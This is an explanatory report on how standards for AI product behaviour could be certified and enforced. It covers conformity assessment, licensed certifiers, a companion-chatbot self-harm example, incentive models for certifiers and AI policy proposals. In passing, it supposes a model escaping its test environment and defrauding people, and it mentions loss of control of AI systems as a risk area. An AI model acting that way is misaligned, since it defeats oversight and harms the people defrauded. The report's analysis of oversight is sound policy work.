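# Safety certification of AI products: how standards for AI behaviour could be made enforceable

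## What it means to certify how an AI product behaves

In safety certification, an independent body checks a product against a published standard and states in writing that the product meets it. Buyers rely on certification for things they cannot check themselves. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, has set standards for electrical shock and fire and tested products against them since 1894, as Reed (2026) recounts in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* Certifying an AI product's behaviour would apply the same process to what a chatbot or an AI agent refuses, encourages, conceals or does without permission. This property is usually called behavioural safety, and it is separate from how well the product's maker is run.

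Little certification of AI behaviour exists yet. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Writing a better test would not be enough to change that. It is harder to establish what conditions the test, the people who apply it and the law behind them must meet before a company can fairly be required to pass.

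### Standards, tests and certificates

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods for repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US measurement institute NIST, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and describes a test for whether a sample withstands it, but the manufacturer may use any material that works. A design standard instead prescribes copper of a given gauge. A standard for AI behaviour would be a performance standard. Developers could train their systems however they liked, provided the systems acted as required.

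The pipe example also shows the difference between a test method and a requirement, which people often confuse. The test method is the procedure for applying pressure and reading the gauge, and the requirement is the number the pipe has to reach. A measurement standard can contain the method without the requirement. Many AI benchmarks, for example, have a careful procedure that produces a score, but there is no agreement on what score is good enough. Even a standard with both parts becomes a compliance requirement only when a statute, a regulator, a court or a large customer attaches a consequence to failing it.

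Conformity assessment means showing that something meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, classifies the work by who does it. The supplier is the first party, a buyer or user is the second, and a body independent of the supplier with no user interest in the product is the third. Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. This matters for AI because developers often commission outside evaluators. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* adds government as a fourth kind of assessor, with a special role where regulation is involved.

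When the evidence is in, someone has to review it, decide whether the product meets the requirement, and sign a statement. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier signs it and a certification if a third party does. Carnahan and Phelps stress that testing alone includes no such statement. A laboratory that reports four harmful replies in 700 conversations has therefore not certified the product. ISO/IEC notes that even a signed certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself.

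An accreditor examines a certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Products are not accredited, though marketers often claim they are. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would accredit AI evaluators.

Several organisations write the standards. ISO and IEC are the international bodies, and their members are national standards organisations. CEN and CENELEC write standards for Europe, where a product that meets certain of them can be presumed to comply with the law. IEEE is a professional association of engineers with a large standards arm. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. UL both writes standards and certifies products, which is common in the trade.

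NIST develops measurement methods and does not regulate. In July 2026 it opened the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most capable models, some of them before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), so the Federation's "entirely" is a little too strong. But these evaluations are tests, not certificates. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to heed the centre, and that the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

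Private bodies are starting to do similar work. Reed's article announces a Youth AI Safety Institute, launched by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which will set standards for products that children use, test the products against them and publish the results. He describes its work as evaluation and leaves enforcement to governments. Its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of its money comes from organisations tied to companies whose chatbots it would presumably test.

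### An organisation, a model or a product

Certificates can cover quite different things. Management-system certification covers an organisation. An auditor compares the company's documented policies and procedures with a standard and checks that staff follow them. ISO 9001, for quality management, is the familiar example, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for organisations that develop or use AI. Such a certificate is worth having, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still ship a bad product, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to hurt himself.

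Testing the model, meaning the trained network, comes closer to testing how a product behaves, but dozens of products may use the same model. Each product adds a system prompt (standing instructions the company places before the user's conversation), filters that block some inputs and outputs, and often tools such as web search or a memory of earlier chats. All of these change behaviour. Edwards reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which makes sense for testing what a malicious user could do with a model. These tests provide little evidence about the replies a teenager gets from an app built on that model.

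The behavioural safety that users experience is a property of the finished product. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, whose electrical safety can't be assured by a standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. A certificate for a chatbot therefore has to specify the model version, system prompt, filters and tools it covers, and probably the languages and whether voice is included. If this scope is narrow, the certificate goes out of date at the next update, but if it is broad, the certifier vouches for configurations it never tested.

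### Three meanings of "licensed"

In proposals for AI certification, the word "licensed" can refer to the mark on a product, the certifier, or the product's right to be sold.

A certification mark is a registered sign that its owner lets other people put on goods that meet the owner's standard. Under the U.S. Code, it can certify the origin, material, quality, accuracy or other characteristics of goods or services. *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US trademark office, shows a dishwasher with two marks on it. The LG trademark shows who made the machine, while the Energy Star mark, which belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency, shows that the machine met the agency's standard for energy efficiency.

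The owner's duties come from the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and they take an indirect form. The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* provision lists them as grounds for striking the mark from the register:

- the owner does not control the mark's use, or cannot legitimately do so;
- the owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark;
- the owner permits its use for some purpose other than certifying;
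- the owner discriminates in refusing to certify, or to go on certifying, someone who meets the standard.

Anyone who believes the registration damages them may petition to cancel it on these grounds at any time, and so may the Federal Trade Commission. In practice, the owner exercises control through licence agreements. According to Finnegan, an intellectual-property law firm, owners deny licences to applicants who don't meet the standard and withdraw them from licensees who stop meeting it.

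For AI, this means that a developer could not register a safety mark and put it on its own chatbot. But the prohibition applies to the registrant, so on its face it would not stop developers from funding a separate body that owns the mark. If a start-up's product meets the standard, the rule on refusals protects it from a certifier that would rather serve its larger rivals. This rule should work better when the standard is precise, because a vague one lets the certifier call any refusal a judgement on the merits. Trademark law does not ensure that the standard is good. An applicant whose mark is already in use must file a copy of its standards and a statement of what the mark certifies, but none of the requirements in the USPTO's guide concerns how demanding those standards are.

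A government can license certifiers, which means it decides who may certify products. Licensing does not by itself require anyone to obtain a certificate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, recognises private laboratories to certify products used at work. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these laboratories must comply with two ISO/IEC standards for testing and certification bodies, follow the agency's own policies, and submit to continuing audits. American AI bills use the term "independent verification organization" for a private body in a similar position.

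**A licensed product.** Certification can also mean that a product may not go on sale until someone approves it. The United States already combines this with licensed certifiers for radio transmitters, which need a certificate that only private bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission may issue. In NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency treats mandatory certification of AI before release as a form of licensing, and judges it impractical to require it for every AI system. Many commenters, including OpenAI, supported licences for the most capable future models. Opponents argued that licensing would entrench the large companies that can afford it, and one commenter added that it could delay fixing errors in products already in use.

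### A companion chatbot, from definition to withdrawal

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and wants a certificate for how it replies to people who mention self-harm. Washington State bills define a companion chatbot as a system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship with a user", according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA considers requiring AI companies to add mental health safeguards*. Laws in nearly a dozen states already require operators to have protocols that detect mentions of self-harm and point users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. An operator can have such a protocol even if its chatbot would fail a test of what it actually writes. This certification scheme is hypothetical, but researchers have built several of its parts.

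A standard must define the behaviour it certifies, because "responds safely" is too vague to test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) breaks safe responding into 16 coded behaviours, some harmful (red) and some protective (green). Endorsing a specific suicide plan as reasonable is red, and so is telling the user that he is probably fine. Affirming a hopeless belief is red only if the chatbot actively agrees that the belief is true; empathy alone is not. *VERA-MH* (2026), a rival test, grades each conversation on whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and keeps to appropriate boundaries for an AI. VERA-MH measures safety but not effectiveness, so a certificate based on it could not support an advertisement that the chatbot relieves depression.

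**Choosing the test set.** The certifier now needs conversations to test the product on. *DistressBench* (2026) provides 718 simulated ones, with scoring rubrics written by clinicians. Of these, 299 are single exchanges and 419 are longer, but nearly all of the longer ones contain exactly three user messages, which is short for a product sold on a relationship that lasts for months. *VERA-MH* uses one language model to play the person in distress and another to grade the finished conversation. This costs little to repeat, but the result depends on how well both models perform.

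Setting a pass mark requires two rules, one for when a conversation fails and one for how many failed conversations a certified product may have. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a single red behaviour fails the conversation, however many protective behaviours accompany it. The *VERA-MH* scale is more graduated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which checked VERA-MH against human judgement, separates replies that could directly harm a user from replies that are merely repetitive or clumsy about offering resources. Neither scoring method supplies the second rule. Spring Health, which helped to launch VERA-MH, concedes in *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) that the field has no common definition of "safe enough".

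The number is hard to choose. If the certifier runs 718 conversations and tolerates no failures, a chatbot that fails independently with probability *p* each time has a (1 − *p*)^718 chance of passing. At a failure rate of 0.4 percent, that chance is nearly 6 percent, so passing is decent evidence that the true rate is below about 0.4 percent but no evidence that it is zero. The Spokesman-Review reports that about 1.2 million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. A failure rate of 0.4 percent would affect about 4,800 of them a week, even if every test conversation resembled a real one.

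To issue the certificate, the certifier reviews the results, decides whether to certify, and signs a statement that names the product version, the edition of the standard and the date. All three licences can affect this step. If the law recognises only licensed certifiers, a certificate from an unlicensed laboratory would have no legal effect, even if the laboratory ran the identical test. A mark licence would let the company show the mark in its app-store listing. If the product itself needs a licence, the company cannot sell the chatbot until the certificate is issued, whereas under a voluntary scheme it could have released the chatbot months earlier.

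**Surveillance after an update.** Three months later the company rewrites the system prompt to make the chatbot warmer. ISO/IEC defines surveillance as systematically repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid. Certifiers of radio transmitters obtain samples from the supplier or the marketplace and check them. A chatbot certifier could open ordinary accounts and rerun the test without notice. But unlike a radio already on sale, a chatbot can change overnight for every user at once, so the scheme needs a rule for which changes require a new test. A new model surely does, and a corrected spelling mistake does not. The warmer system prompt probably should, because it may make the chatbot more likely to agree with a despairing user. If the product needs a licence, the same rule could delay urgent repairs, unless the law allows safety fixes to be released first and tested afterwards.

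Suppose a retest finds that a certified chatbot tells suicidal users they are not at risk. The certifier can temporarily suspend the certificate while the company fixes the problem, or withdraw it. Under a mark licence, the company must then remove the mark but may keep selling the chatbot. A mark owner that doesn't enforce this risks losing its registration for failing to control how the mark is used. If the certifier knew of the failure and did nothing, the government can revoke the certifier's licence, which also puts its other certificates in doubt. Withdrawing the certificate takes the chatbot off the market only if the product needs a licence to be sold.

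## Theory: the proposals for licensed certifiers and the models behind them

Companies will seek certification voluntarily only if it earns them more than it costs. The simplest way is for customers to pay more for a certified product. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why customers may refuse to pay for quality without a signal such as certification. A used-car seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price. As they leave, the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again.

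The same could happen to companion chatbots. Suppose parents would pay $15 a month for a chatbot they knew was safe and $9 for one they knew was careless. The safe one costs $13 a month to supply and the careless one $8. If parents can't tell them apart and think both equally likely, they will pay at most $12, so the careful company loses $1 a month on every customer. It either quits or becomes careless, and once parents expect carelessness, they will pay only $9. A certificate that parents trust would let the careful company charge $15 and make $2 a month per customer, compared with $1 if it were careless, so it will pay for certification that costs less than $1 a month per customer.

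Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Certification* (2021). Many companies have published ethics principles, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' systems meet them. A certifier inspects from the inside and reports what it finds, which tells outsiders more of what insiders know and gives insiders a reason to meet the criteria. The paper uses the word certification broadly enough to include Finland's Elements of AI, a course for citizens, in its survey of existing programmes.

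The premium depends on the buyer being the person at risk. Parents will pay to protect their own child, but a business that buys a coding agent gains nothing when the agent refuses to help some other customer attack a hospital, so it has little reason to pay extra for an agent certified to refuse. For harms to third parties, the law has to supply the reward or the penalty.

Alessandro Lizzeri showed in a 1999 model that even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. In the model, a single certifier chooses its fee and how much to disclose. Suppose that a chatbot's safety is worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. The certifier charges just under $50 and certifies every applicant. Buyers know that every applicant gets a certificate, so they pay $50, the average value, for a certified chatbot. They pay nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume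 that only the worst product would go without. Every company therefore buys the certificate, and the certifier keeps nearly all the money buyers spend. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. These results are a reason not to let a certifier choose its own pass mark, at least while it has no serious rival.

### Regulatory markets

Most later proposals derive from a design by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) divides the work between government and licensed private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several regulators in each field. An AI company buys the services of one of these regulators, which then regulates it directly, while the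 government checks that the regulators achieve the outcomes. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments make buying these services a condition of operating lawfully.

For the companion chatbot, the government might decide that no more than one in 10,000 conversations about self-harm may contain a reply that endorses suicide. One regulator could test the chatbot with simulated users every night. Another could use a classifier to check a sample of real conversations, or build a fast complaints procedure. If the classifier were cheaper and caught more of these replies, the regulator using it would win clients. Regulators could also tailor their services to countries that set different outcomes, and Hadfield and Clark do not think worldwide coordination would be necessary.

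A company that chooses and pays its regulator may choose the laxest one. Clark and Hadfield try to prevent this by requiring every regulator to achieve the outcome set by the government, so that regulators compete on other things, such as price and convenience.

This answer works only if the government can measure the outcome. It could estimate a chatbot's rate of harmful replies within weeks, because users generate so many conversations. The rate of rare disasters is much harder to estimate. If a lax regulator's clients cause a disaster in one year out of 20, the regulator still has a 77 percent chance of a clean record after five years. A regulator whose clients cause a disaster in one year out of 100 has a 95 percent chance. Five clean years are therefore weak evidence of which kind of regulator the government has licensed. Hadfield and Clark do not expect regulatory markets to work in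 all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the hardest cases for them.

### A certificate that protects against lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House science office, would make certification voluntary and reward it with legal protection. Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an analysis that quotes his paper at length, sets out the procedure:

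1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry.
2. Each body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that opts in has to meet one body's standards, and that body audits it once a year.
4. Certification shields the developer from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over other people's misuse of its models.
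5. The body can withdraw the shield from a developer that breaks the rules, and the commission can revoke the licence of a body that ignores violations.

A developer loses the shield if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The shield does not cover harm from a model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding people, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball also allows for a ceiling, such as $500 million of property damage, above which the protection would weaken or disappear.

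Ball begins his case for the shield by comparing AI models to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks an AI model is a similar general-purpose platform. The comparison is weaker when a chatbot writes the fraudster's words instead of just carrying them, since its developer can train it to refuse. The shield also removes one reason developers are careful, the threat of lawsuits, so the certifier's standard has to improve safety at least as much as lawsuits would have.

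The shield would probably do little for the maker of a companion chatbot, because it protects against claims over misuse, and nobody has misused a chatbot that tells a suicidal user he is probably fine. Ball would also certify companies rather than models. He argues that the most advanced model is soon outdated while the company that made it remains, and that a rule aimed at the company can also cover internal models, research practices and security. The licensed bodies could still test models, and Ball lists model evaluations among their functions, but the certificate would be closer to a management-system certificate than to a statement about how one product behaves.

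Ball prefers several private bodies to one public regulator partly because he fears capture, in which an interest group gets a regulator to serve its own purposes. AI companies are one such group, but professions that fear automation might also lobby a central agency, for example to require that a licensed human review every piece of AI legal advice. If one agency had general powers over AI, all these groups could focus their lobbying on it. He would therefore deny the commission broad rulemaking authority and let it do little more than issue and revoke licenses and conduct investigations.

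Every licensed body's certificate gives the same protection from lawsuits, so a developer that cares only about that protection will still want the laxest certifier. Ball's main deterrent is that when the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier that looks careless. But the commission has a reason to hesitate, because revocation could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including developers that had followed every rule.

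*Liability for Misuse of Models* accepts the idea of a marketplace but suggests repairs. Certifiers would post capital that they forfeit if they perform badly, since losing money already paid in hurts more than losing income that may never arrive. They would also have to disclose their methods and results. Developers would carry insurance and lose the liability shield above a ceiling much lower than $500 million. The paper suggests two to three times the median "nuclear" verdict of $23.8 million, or roughly $48 million to $71 million. Insurers would then have their own reasons to examine the certifier's work.

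Asked for a working precedent, Ball pointed to the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market. A company can list there only if it has hired one of several competing private advisers, which confirms that the company meets the admission rules and reports breaches to the exchange. The example shows that such a structure can exist, but not that the advisers are strict.

### Independent verification organizations

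Fathom (2026), an American nonprofit, also wants competing private certifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The main difference from Ball's plan is that the government writes the requirement. In a statement welcoming a federal bill on frontier models, Fathom endorses holding developers and verifiers to a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers choose their own test methods and can improve them without waiting for a new law. The government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

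This arrangement deals with part of the problem Lizzeri described, because a certifier cannot openly lower the requirement, but the certifier can still pick an easy test. "Adequate mitigation" is so open to interpretation that the choice of test may decide who passes. A numerical standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful replies, would leave less room for interpretation.

The benefit to the developer depends on the risk. Hadfield, who developed the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom, explains in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that companies could opt in to verification for everyday risks, such as an unreliable business agent or a chatbot that might steer a teenager towards self-harm. For these risks, the developer mostly gains trust. She would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models and let a court block a product that a verifier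 finds too dangerous. Under the federal discussion draft of June 2026, the developer hires the IVO that examines it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

Hadfield calls the process an independent crash test of the products themselves. The committee's summary of the same draft describes a broader, more administrative review, in which the IVO would check the developer's compliance with the law and judge its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. A developer could do well on much of this review even if its product behaved badly, so the crash-test analogy holds only if the IVO also tests the product and the result affects its decision.

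Crash tests also rest on decades of engineering, and AI has nothing comparable. Hadfield accepts that the tests don't exist yet, and that evaluators who probe a model cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. She treats this gap as a reason to license verifiers. She thinks the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. She argues that a legal market for verification would bring them investment and talent, which would improve the science.

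This is a reasonable argument for paying people to invent better tests, but a weaker one for relying on the certificates they issue in the meantime. Developers pay to pass and have no particular reason to fund tests that find more faults, so the market will reward better tests only if the government or the public can recognise them. Until then, certifiers could make narrower claims. They can currently support the claim that a product "gave no reply endorsing suicide in 718 test conversations", but not the claim that it is "safe for teenagers".

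California legislators have tried repeatedly to require independent audits of AI systems, but no bill has become law with that requirement intact. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the existing field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee thinks the letter may help explain this record. It sees the main obstacle as the lack of a framework that settles who may audit, by what standard, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. A state could write that framework now. If it waits for a mature profession before creating any demand for audits, that profession may never develop.

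The Chamber has a better point about who writes the standards. It doubts that the seven-person commission proposed in Fathom's California bill could judge technical standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and education at once. Established standards organisations use thousands of specialists over many years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests more staff, or working groups that draft standards for each field and pass them to the commission. That would help with expertise but do less about the time needed to develop standards.

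### Approval before release, on the aviation model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop the release of an AI model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the most capable models to aeroplanes, which need technical testing supervised by the Federal Aviation Administration. He writes that Anthropic previously favoured disclosure laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the serious ones. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or authorised private organisations could do the testing. He calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, a term from Hadfield and Clark.

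The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay sets out the procedure. The developer tests its own model in the four areas and publishes a risk report at least every six months. It must also regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the developer's most capable models, and publishes a review that states any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. A government agency may then act if the reports are missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Remedies range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

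The evaluator's review is an expert opinion that may lead the agency to act. It is not strictly a certification, because nobody has set a pass mark. A favourable review also gives the developer less legal protection than Ball's certificate would. Anthropic says compliance should confer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under other state law, so an injured person could still sue a developer whose reviews had all been favourable.

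In his essay, Amodei says the government should have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Under Anthropic's framework, some such power should ultimately exist, but the framework offers several versions and would let policymakers begin with a lighter one. OpenAI had made its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that proposal cannot block deployment. The institute also notes that most of what OpenAI's regime would need, including the assessing institutions, does not exist, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of building it.

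Anthropic is a large developer proposing strict rules for its own industry, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance. The rules' limited scope partly addresses that criticism. They apply only to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (total computing work) and that also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt. This protects small rivals but leaves a safety gap, since a small company may one day be able to train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed may fall and says a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

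Size thresholds do not remove every advantage that today's leading developers have. If evaluators build their methods around the leaders' models and paperwork, a newcomer that crosses the threshold will have to adapt to those methods. Public standards and consistent treatment would help, and Anthropic proposes letting developers challenge a remedy quickly in court.

To guard against political abuse, Anthropic also suggests that the agency might act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. The evaluator's independence would then matter much more. If the developer's report is reassuring and a qualified evaluator agrees, the agency would have no grounds to stop the release, even if its own scientists thought both were wrong.

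Anthropic recognises this danger, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators be randomly assigned to developers in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer. None of this is compulsory in the framework, whose basic requirement is still that the developer engage an evaluator.

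### Review by a government agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the government do the review. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he objected that the administration's framework for sharing models before release was voluntary. He credited Anthropic with cooperating over its Mythos model but said the country could not count on every developer to do the same.

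Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release or a release after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

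Gottheimer says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter when testing whether a model can help design a weapon, because the evaluator needs to know what useful help would look like, and much of that knowledge is classified. They hardly matter for companion chatbots, because clinicians can judge replies about suicide without a clearance.

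A government reviewer earns no fee from the developer and has no competitors, so developers cannot shop around. But if the government misses the deadline for the required review, the bill allows the developer to release the model. The deadline protects companies from long delays, though a staff shortage at the NSA could let models be released unreviewed. Private certifiers could hire more people when demand rose. Anthropic would ideally like an agency able to do the evaluators' work, and says such an agency could eventually supplement or even replace them.

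### Shopping for a certificate

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled what happens when sellers choose their assessors. They wanted to explain why credit-rating agencies had given top ratings to so many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In their model, an agency can understate risk to win business, a seller can buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. Adding a second agency can make inflated ratings a bigger problem, because the seller can then choose between the two. Ratings become more inflated in booms and when more investors take them at face value.

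This seems to conflict with Lizzeri's finding that competition can make certifiers disclose more, but the models differ in what certifiers can do. Lizzeri's certifiers keep to the disclosure rules they announced, so they compete over those rules. The rating agencies can bias their reports, and their clients can withhold the unfavourable ones.

Shopping among certifiers can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 10 percent chance of passing any one certifier's test. A developer that submits it to five certifiers and hides the failures has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one certificate, if the tests' errors are independent. If all five use the same test, their errors will mostly coincide, so the extra applications will help the developer less. The drawback of a uniform test is that every certifier will miss any hazard the test doesn't detect.

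Bolton and his co-authors suggest making the seller pay before it learns the result, and publishing every rating. An AI scheme could require developers to register each assessment before it begins. The certifier would collect its fee whatever it found, and would publish failures as well as passes. Anthropic's framework already includes part of this, since it requires evaluators to publish their reviews.

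### How large a penalty has to be

A certifier that fails a client's product may lose the client, but it may lose its licence if it passes a product it should have failed. Suppose the licence is worth $60 million in future profits, $10 million of which would come from this client. If the certifier is strict and the client leaves, it keeps $50 million. If it gives in and the government has a 10 percent chance of catching it and revoking the licence, it can expect to keep 90 percent of $60 million, or $54 million, so giving in is more profitable. At a 20 percent chance it can expect $48 million, so it does better by being strict.

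The break-even chance is one in six, which is also the client's share of the certifier's business. If every client brings in the same revenue, the required chance of losing the licence is one divided by the number of clients. For a certifier with 50 companion-chatbot makers as clients, a 2 percent chance is enough to keep it honest, provided that strictness with one client doesn't drive away the others. The required chance rises to 50 percent if the certifier's only clients are two frontier developers. There are few frontier developers, so a market in certificates is least trustworthy for the models that could do the most damage, unless the certifier stands to lose something besides its licence.

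Requiring certifiers to post capital helps here. If each of the two clients is worth $10 million, an $80 million bond that the certifier forfeits along with its licence lowers the break-even chance from 50 percent to 10 percent. But few small evaluators could raise $80 million. A bond large enough to keep certifiers honest might leave only the biggest accounting and testing firms in the business, when the field already has too few certifiers. An insurer or an industry fund could put up the money, but then the evaluator would have less of its own to lose.

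A certifier loses its licence only if someone discovers that the product was unsafe, shows that a competent certifier would have noticed, and persuades the government to act. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50 and 40 percent, the overall chance is only 10 percent. Ball's rule that revocation strips every client of its legal protection gives developers more to lose, but it probably also makes the government less likely to act. A government could more easily use graduated penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients.

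Random assignment largely removes the $10 million temptation, because a certifier wins no business by being lenient if developers cannot choose their certifier. The certifier may still be lazy, however. A thorough test costs more than a superficial one, so the certifier saves money by doing less if neither the developer nor the government can tell the difference.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets to study how the government should pay private regulators. They use evolutionary game theory, in which participants gradually copy the strategies that have earned the most. In the model, AI companies can develop safely or cut corners to get ahead of their rivals, and regulators can invest in detecting unsafe behaviour or save the expense.

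In the model, paying regulators for each violation they catch works badly. When regulators are vigilant, companies behave, so the regulators earn no bounties. They then stop investing in detection, and companies learn that they can cut corners again. Bova and his co-authors recommend that the government always pay regulators except when it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A good regulator then earns money even when all its clients are safe. A revocable licence works in much the same way, since the certifier keeps collecting fees until someone shows that it passed a product it should have failed.

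The model is a limited guide to frontier AI, where a few companies plan deliberately and may have no large population to copy. Its recommendation also depends on the government finding out what the regulator missed. For ordinary chatbots, the government could buy accounts and retest a sample of certified products. Suppose a retest exposes a bad pass half the time, and the certifier always loses its licence when that happens. To deter the certifier with six equal clients, the government would have to retest more than a third of its products. If the certifier had only two clients and no bond, retesting both products would barely reach the break-even point, and the government would by then be doing most of the testing itself.

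## Measurement studies: whether tests of behaviour can support a certificate

Governments can catch careless certifiers by retesting certified products, but only if the test is sound. If two competent laboratories would often reach different results on the same chatbot, a failed retest is weak grounds for revoking anybody's licence. A certificate can rest on a test only under these conditions:

- The standard defines the behaviour precisely enough for strangers to classify the same reply in the same way.
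- The test is valid, which means that a good result is evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.
- Different laboratories get about the same result for the same product.
- The pass mark has a justification.
- Developers cannot raise their scores without making the product safer.
- A rule settles which changes to the product require a new test.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, publishes AILuminate, which grades general-purpose chatbots on their replies to prompts that invite harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes both the method and its known faults, which makes the benchmark a good one to check against the six conditions. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm (including suicide), and indiscriminate weapons such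 as nerve gas. Five more cause other kinds of harm: nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law, are hazards only in some settings. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply.

Most of the definitions allow a reply to give information about a subject such as violent crime, but not to enable, encourage or endorse it. A character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot may not do so in its own voice. For specialised advice, a reply passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot could therefore recommend the wrong dose of a drug, tell the user to consult a doctor, and pass in that category.

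Two standards can also disagree even when both are clearly defined. One of the companion-chatbot tests described earlier fails a chatbot that tells a suicidal user he is probably fine. AILuminate's definition forbids replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, and false reassurance seems to do none of these. A chatbot could therefore fail the first test and pass AILuminate's, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

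The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps them secret. Developers can use a practice set of the same size, from the same pool, to look for problems before they apply for a grade. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts an attack to the model's replies.

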